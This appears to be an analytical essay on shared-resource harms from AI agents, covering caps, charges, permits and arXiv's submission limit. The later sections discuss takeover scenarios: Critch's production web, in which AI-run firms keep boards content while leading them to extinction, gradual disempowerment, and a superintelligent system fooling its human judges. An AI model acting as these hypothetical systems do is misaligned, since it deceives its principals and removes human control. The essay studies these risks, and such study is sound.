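Uncertainty about the damage favours neither a charge nor a cap, as long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about what tasks are worth. A regulator who misjudges the damage will set either one at the wrong level, and the resulting losses will be equally large.

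The figures for the cap also depend on the places going to the most valuable tasks, which requires an auction or resellable permits. If the service handed out 600,000 places by lottery, the average gain with the threshold would be $600,000, less than with the charge. Most limits on automated use today do not let users trade their allowances.

The owner of a server can often do better by letting the price move with the load than by setting a fixed price. But fast-changing prices are risky when many agents react to them in the same way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Australia's Gradient Institute prepared for the government in August 2026, describes shopping agents that all rush to the cheapest seller, push its price up, and then all rush to the next. It suggests requiring a delay between an agent's decision and the transaction, to give people and other agents time to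 respond.

### Permits for AI computing

Bornstein and Bedi want governments to give AI companies tradable allowances for the power they use to answer users. A company could sell any allowances it didn't use, and would have to buy more if it needed them. Bornstein and Bedi expect this to cut emissions and give small, efficient companies a new source of income.

They support the idea with a model of a company weighing better performance against the cost of computing. Without permits, the company uses (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) units of computing, where a is the cost per unit and k describes how quickly performance improves. If permits trade at price b, it uses (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, computing falls from 10 units to about 7.1.

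That result doesn't depend on the size of the allowance. The allowance determines whether the company buys or sells permits, but the whole reduction comes from the price b, which is an input to the model. A tax of b would have the same effect, so we learn little about caps from the proof.

The proposed scheme would not cap the total either. Each company's allowance is the number of calculations it performs, multiplied by a benchmark for power per calculation and an adjustment factor. If the benchmark is 10 units of power for a block of calculations and a company needs only 9, every extra block earns it one spare unit to sell, so doubling its computing would double its spare allowances. A company that needs 11 units has to buy only one for each extra block, which covers an eleventh of the extra power it uses. The scheme is an efficiency standard with trading, so it rewards using less power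 per calculation, but the total can keep growing, as Google's emissions per prompt showed.

Bornstein and Bedi chose this design because they think equal allowances would force popular services to turn users away. They also worry about "AI leakage", their term for companies moving to countries without a scheme, which might happen if companies had to buy all their permits. They leave out training because they fear that capping it would hold back research. These concerns are fair, but allowances that grow with use can't protect a resource that fails once total use passes a threshold.

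### Liability

Taxes and permits require somebody to predict the harm. A court can wait until the harm has happened and make those responsible pay, and the prospect of paying should make developers more careful. But before suing, the people harmed have to notice the damage, work out who caused it and decide that a lawsuit is worthwhile. Nobody sues over a split-second delay, and although the operator of a failed server might sue over the whole outage, it has to show who sent the load.

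*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says this is difficult when agents belong to different organisations, because each organisation keeps its own logs and nothing links them. It recommends a shared system of agent identities, a log that nobody can secretly alter, and records that each participant signs.

Even with perfect records, a defendant can say that the server would have failed without its tasks. Courts have sometimes allowed claims despite a similar defence. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug couldn't tell which company had made the pills, and California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers according to market share. That suits a drug whose doses are all about equally dangerous, but on a congested server, dividing the damage by share would let too many tasks run, as equal shares did in the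 million-task example.

### Rules that users make for themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that had lasted for generations without a tax or a private owner. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that in the successful ones it was clear who could use the resource, users helped make the rules, people watched for cheating, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offences.

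One of her cases is the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade citizens to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Everybody could count cows, so nobody had to estimate the damage. Splitting a herd among relatives wouldn't have done much to get around the limit, because the family still needed enough hay for all the cows.

AI companies could in principle make similar agreements, but a company that holds back alone may just leave more for the others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore argues that voluntary restraint is unlikely to work and proposes that the shared platform enforce the rules. The platform could ration use or charge for it, and automatically slow or pause agents when the total passes set levels. Under the framework, those levels would stay secret so that agents can't exploit them. But agents can't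 plan around a limit they don't know, whereas with a published price they would know what one more request costs.

All this assumes a platform that can set terms for everyone who uses it. On the open internet, no authority can require every agent to identify itself, and one user can appear as many. The framework cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could trace over 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each. A limit per agent would be almost meaningless there, and the framework suggests tying every agent to a verified person instead.

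### Two papers a month

In October 2026, arXiv, the site where many scientists post papers before peer review, introduced a limit per person. Monthly submissions had risen from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The increase strained the time of staff and volunteer moderators, who check papers before they appear. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets.

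Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a calendar month, whatever their field. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced the rule, explains that people used to be able to produce independent papers only so fast, and moderators had to restrain only the few who far exceeded that pace. AI tools have put that practical limit in doubt. Boboris called the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

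Some details of the limit are well chosen. According to the news site The Insider, rejected papers count towards it because moderators have to spend time on them too. The Insider also quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. If he is right, a limit per person restrains those authors.

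The cap did not bring the total down. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. That was 4.4% more than in September, while growth over the previous two years had averaged about 2.9% a month. Both months had 22 weekdays, so extra weekdays don't explain the rise. Submissions might have risen more without the cap, and one month is too little to judge by. The count also doesn't show whether the papers took less time to moderate.

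But there was never much reason to expect a lower total. A limit of two papers per person each month allows twice as many papers as there are submitters, so it doesn't cap the total if the number of submitters can grow freely. October's record would have fitted within the limit if 21,076 people had sent two papers each. If 100,000 people had papers to send, the limit would allow 200,000 a month, nearly five times the record.

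Real submitters can get around the limit too, because a paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it. The blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would take turns uploading. Five colleagues can submit ten papers a month this way without breaking any rule. Counting a paper against all its authors would stop this but would punish people for collaborating. Dividing the count equally among the authors would reward them for adding more authors.

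arXiv has also made it harder to become a submitter. Since 21 January 2026, as Library Learning Space (2026) reports, newcomers have needed the endorsement of an established author in their field, where an email address from a university or similar institution used to be enough. CERN Courier (2026) describes a further rule under which authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as references that don't exist. The two rules support each other, since a suspension means little to somebody who can return under another name. They resemble the boundaries and penalties in Ostrom's villages, although a year's ban for a first offence is hardly a penalty that starts small.

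These rules also burden people who did nothing to cause the surge in submissions. An honest newcomer may not know anyone who can endorse them. The same limit also applies to fields growing at very different rates. The Insider reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence section rose more than sixfold in two years, while the blogger paulgp found that annual growth in economics papers rose only from 14% to 19%. Times Higher Education reports that some prolific authors say their output can be explained.

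A cap on the total would protect the moderators' time directly, but arXiv would then have to choose among papers. If it took the first 40,000 each month, people would rush to submit on the first of the month. An auction would favour rich universities. To choose the best papers, moderators would have to read them, and they have too little time for that.

A refundable deposit might work better than either. Bornstein and Bedi discuss deposits as a way to reward efficient AI training, and mention that people in Michigan returned 95% of bottles within a year of the state's deposit scheme starting. If arXiv took a deposit for each paper and returned it on acceptance, someone who sent twenty bad papers would lose twenty deposits, whether they used one account or twenty. But authors with little money would have to risk some of it on the moderators' judgement.

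### Charging automated visitors

The same reasoning applies to websites. A limit on requests from each internet address is a cap per person, and crawlers get around it by spreading their requests over thousands of home connections. With a price per request, they would pay the same total however they spread the requests, but only if the site could collect it from every visitor, including human readers. To let people in free, the site has to tell them apart from programs, but the most troublesome crawlers pose as people.

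Some websites have begun to try charging crawlers anyway. In July 2025 Cloudflare started testing a service called "pay per crawl", which lets a site answer a crawler's request with a price instead of a page. The crawler's operator can then pay or go without. A company that disguises its crawler as an ordinary browser never sees the price, so the system mainly charges operators who identify their crawlers honestly. A price alone gives operators no reason to do so, but the Wikimedia Foundation gives them one by allowing more requests from those who identify themselves.

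The evidence for blocking is better than the evidence for charging. Weird Gloop and git.kernel.org block much of their automated traffic, and refusing a request saves most of the work of answering it. But blocking may not reduce the number of requests crawlers send, and some programs respond to a refusal by trying again, as GitHub found in August.

There is much less evidence that prices reduce the load. A website could test this by charging crawlers for a random selection of its pages and comparing traffic on those pages with traffic on the free ones. It would also have to count disguised crawlers, since a fall in paying crawlers might only mean that more of them had stopped identifying themselves.

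## Could such side effects add up to a global catastrophe?

A website slowed by crawlers returns to normal soon after they leave, but some researchers think that many separate AI systems, each doing its own job, could together cause harm from which humanity never recovers. Their scenarios describe a possible future, so their argument depends on whether each step is plausible.

### The production web

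The best-known of these stories comes from Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Competing software companies start selling an AI "management assistant" that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through almost every industry. Highly automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, forming a network Critch calls the production web. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these firms.

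Each firm's objective is roughly to maximise production in its own industry. People benefit at first, because the firms sell them huge amounts of goods very cheaply. Regulators can't follow how the firms operate, and courts that judge companies by their effect on consumers find nothing to object to. By the time everybody realises that the firms' objectives don't include human survival, people depend on the firms for basic needs and can't shut them down. The firms gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

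Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers, and in another, the banks automate themselves instead of losing the firms' business. The ending stays the same because competition drives the process, whichever company or AI system carries out each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. Correcting a single AI system would therefore change little, much as withdrawing one task changes nothing once a million tasks have together passed the damage threshold.

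### Would aligned systems let it happen?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments under Critch's post. An AI system is aligned with its user, roughly, if it tries to do what the user wants. Christiano agreed that a firm whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would automate, trade and grow as fast as it could. But he argued that it would also hand over its wealth when the shareholders asked. Shareholders need food and oxygen to survive, so if these ran short, aligned machines should work as hard to supply them as they had worked on building factories. He asked why none of the AI chief executives would tell their boards where things were heading and help them reach an agreement with other firms. He concluded that the systems in the story must be misaligned with their own users, which is a problem alignment researchers already work on.

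Critch answered that boards would give up control a little at a time. In his scenario, the AI chief executive at first checks its decisions with the board. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to decide without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law may hinder.

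Christiano didn't accept that such a system was aligned. He considered it a central example of misalignment for an AI to keep its board content from day to day while knowing that its actions will lead to the board's death. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against rounding 0.9999 up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. This matters only if each system's failings multiply the others'. If a million systems each give their users 99.99% of what they wanted and the losses simply add up, the users still get 99.99% overall.

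The two also disagreed about how much it would cost a firm to look after people. Critch feared that firms with no aim except growth would outcompete firms with other values. Christiano thought the disadvantage would be tiny. He imagined an economy that reinvests 99% of its income, with a group inside it that reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people. He estimated that the group's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the amount reinvested, the fall is closer to a third, and the group still ends up nearly 7,000 times richer than at the start. This assumes that the faster growers respect other people's property, and Christiano saw war and insecure property rights as more obvious ways for competition to cause harm.

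Another commenter, Carl Shulman, noted that the United States, its main allies and China produced about two-fifths of the world's output. Their governments already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, they would tell the leaders that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was going to die. Critch still put the chance of a race between cultures ending in human extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single system. Those were personal estimates from 2021, and he didn't derive them from a model.

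Shulman's point shows how this case differs from the flight search. A user in the million-task example bears almost none of the harm from their own task, so they have little reason to negotiate. A company director who faces extinction has a very strong reason to, and a few governments could enforce an agreement. The larger the harm, the more reason everyone has to seek a deal, provided they foresee the harm. But a company that slows down alone still gains nothing if the others carry on.

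### Control and cooperation

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) offers a way to separate the two positions. In a delegation game, several people each leave their decisions to their own AI agent, and the agents then interact. A control failure occurs when an agent doesn't act as its user would want, as when a self-driving car takes the motorway although its passenger prefers the coast road. If both passengers want the motorway and both cars take it, causing a jam, that is a cooperation failure.

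Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect control alone guarantees users almost nothing. In some games, every agent has exactly its user's preferences and pursues them without error, but the users still lose nearly everything they could have gained in the only equilibrium. For example, suppose two companies each earn $100 if neither expands and $1 if both do. If only one expands, it earns $101 and the other earns nothing. Each company earns $1 more by expanding, whatever the other does, so both expand and earn $1 instead of $100. The million-task example is also a cooperation failure, since every AI system does what its user asked.

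Critch's warning about rounding up also has some support. Sourbut and colleagues show that in some games, very small mistakes by the agents can take everyone from the best possible result to nearly the worst, though they add that many games are much more forgiving. In their simulations of small random games, users did better as either control or cooperation improved.

But the model assumes that users have delegated every decision, so only the agents act. Christiano's reply instead assumes that an aligned system can warn its user, who can then change the instructions or negotiate. In the game with two companies, an enforceable contract would gain each company $99. The production web, as Critch wrote it, seems to require both kinds of failure at once: the firms cannot agree, and their AI systems carry on when their own users would want them to stop.

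Every person in a delegation game also has their own agent, but in a real economy, many people own no shares and have no AI system working for them in the boardroom. An AI that serves its company's owners perfectly could still leave these people with less and less.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because neither can run without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies have good reason to produce what people want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems took over most of this work, people would lose much of their leverage even if they kept the vote. The paper compares this to states funded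 by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

Without anyone intending harm, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until ordinary households couldn't afford necessities, even as total output grew. Much of this would be a pecuniary effect, like the more expensive airline seats, so a tax on external damage wouldn't prevent it. People could therefore starve because they had nothing left to sell, even if every side effect were priced correctly.

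Kulveit and colleagues warn that sharing out the wealth, the obvious remedy, would leave people dependent on payments from a government that no longer depends on them. They also argue that institutions can drift away from human interests even when each AI system follows its own specification exactly, so aligning the systems one by one isn't enough. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

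Christiano's reply is weaker here than against the production web. These AI systems needn't deceive or disobey anyone, because the people who lose out were never their users. But the argument also requires that AI replace human labour almost everywhere and that voters fail to secure a share of the wealth while they still can.

Other accounts are less about jobs than about several kinds of harm building up together. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations combine in this way.

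Jedlička objects that these gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline. People who feel threatened organise, protest and vote, and technologies rarely develop without interference. This is a good reason to doubt any scenario in which society drifts into disaster without resisting. The objection is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider resistance. They expect AI companies to spend their growing wealth on political influence, and think that automated policing could make protest ineffective. Jedlička also suggests that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

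### The record of ordinary pollution

Small side effects can add up to a catastrophe only if the harm keeps growing with scale, institutions are too slow or too compromised to stop it, the damage can't be repaired, and efforts to reduce it lag behind its growth. Pollution has often met some of these conditions, and the results have varied widely.

Overusing most resources does only limited harm. A flood of fare searches can't do much more than put an airline's website out of action. A global catastrophe requires damage to something that everyone needs and nobody can replace, and such damage is much harder to stop if it happens quickly. In a fast version of Critch's story, each automated factory builds five more every day. Starting from a single factory, and at one hectare each, the factories would cover as much land as all the world's arable land, about 1.4 billion hectares, within 12 days.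 Today's factories take months or years to build, which gives governments far longer to react.

Governments have sometimes used that time well. In 1974, chemists warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The harm from any one spray can was negligible. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to restrict the gases, and they have since ended nearly all production. It helped that only a few companies made CFCs, so governments didn't have to supervise the millions of people who used them. AI is similar to the extent that most tasks run on models from a few developers.

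Leaded petrol went on sale in the 1920s, and its makers defended it for decades. The last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's long campaign as another case of a business using its wealth to influence governments and public opinion. AI could make slow institutions more dangerous. Trivedi and colleagues point out that developers can update an AI system in days, while an organisation may take months to change its policies and new laws can take years. A delay like the 13 years between the warning about CFCs and the treaty could be far too long if the harm doubled every few months.

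Recovery can also be slow, if it happens at all. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in about 2066. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992, intending to reopen it after two years, but didn't end the ban until 2024. Crowded websites and overworked code reviewers can recover much faster. Kulveit and colleagues are more worried about losing the ability to reverse course. Even brutal governments have needed human workers and soldiers, and they tend to collapse if they can't meet people's basic needs. A government that ran on AI might not have this weakness.

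Reducing the harm from each task may not reduce the total. If the number of tasks doubles every year while the harm per task falls by 30%, total harm grows by 40% a year and is about 29 times as large after ten years. American power plants have cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by more than 90% since 1990, when Congress passed a law capping the total. The world has no such cap on carbon dioxide, and emissions from fossil fuels were over 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990, even though clean energy had become much cheaper. Carbon dioxide is the most worrying precedent because emissions kept rising for decades after governments recognised the problem.

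A response can even add to the problem, according to a theoretical model in *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026). The debt is work that people produced with AI and couldn't check or repeat unaided. Each period without a crisis makes relying on AI seem safer, reducing the perceived risk of a crisis by a fixed proportion. If that proportion is 10%, ten such periods reduce a perceived risk of 10% to about 3.5%, while growing reliance raises the true risk. After a crisis, firms under pressure to keep up their output repair the failures with more AI, which makes the next crisis worse.

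Meng suggests a tax on AI use that increases with society's total reliance on it, which resembles charging each task for its marginal damage. The spiral follows partly from the model's assumptions, including that the debt compounds faster than unaided skills fade and that people judge the risk only by how often crises have occurred. The model therefore shows how abatement could fall behind, but it isn't evidence that this is happening.

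### One system that weighs everything

A single AI system in charge of every task would have no competitors to bargain with. In the million-task example, it would take the total into account and run 400,000 tasks. If its values were right, it would count the burden on strangers as carefully as the benefit to users.

If it instead gave harm to other people half the proper weight, it would run 800,000 tasks, and the net gain would be zero. At 40% of the proper weight or less, it would run all one million tasks and do no better than a million separate assistants. The danger of Bostrom's sovereign is that an error in its values would affect every user's tasks, rather than one user's as with a separate assistant, and people might have no power left to correct it.

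Trivedi and colleagues give a further reason for doubt, which is that people and institutions change their behaviour in response to a powerful system. A system that had learned everything from the past could still mispredict the effects of its own arrival, so complete information about today's totals wouldn't be enough.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed almost the opposite in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people could get the benefits of superintelligence from many AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. A translation service can be better than any human translator without having plans for the rest of the world. Services can also help develop other services while people decide which ones to build and use. People can compare the work of several systems, and differences between them make it harder for the systems to collude.

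Drexler's approach avoids giving one system control over everything, which is a large advantage if nobody knows how to give such a system the right values. But somebody outside the services would still have to monitor their total effect, as with any large number of bounded tasks.

Even one bounded task may be harder to specify than it looks. A common example in online discussions of AI safety is an AI that has to put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubts that this is simpler than pursuing human values in general. Most of the difficulty is in defining "undesirable", because the designer has to say which of countless possible effects people would mind. Kosoy thinks a given agent's goals may have a shorter mathematical description than that. Yudkowsky replied that people's actual preferences about unfamiliar situations would be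 much harder to learn than limited, correctable behaviour, partly because a very intelligent system could fool the people who judge its answers.

Another participant suggested building a system that thinks only about a small volume of space, so that it wouldn't make plans involving people. A critic answered that a machine working intensely inside one cubic metre, with no regard for anything else, could release enormous amounts of waste heat outside it. Narrowing what an ordinary assistant considers may likewise make it less likely to scheme, but it also makes the assistant more likely to ignore harm to other people.

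A designer doesn't need a complete account of human values to deal with harms that somebody can measure. For example, an airline can estimate the cost of a second's delay, and a government can put a price on a ton of carbon dioxide. Kosoy's objection is stronger for harms that nobody has thought to measure, and a charge or cap wouldn't cover those either.
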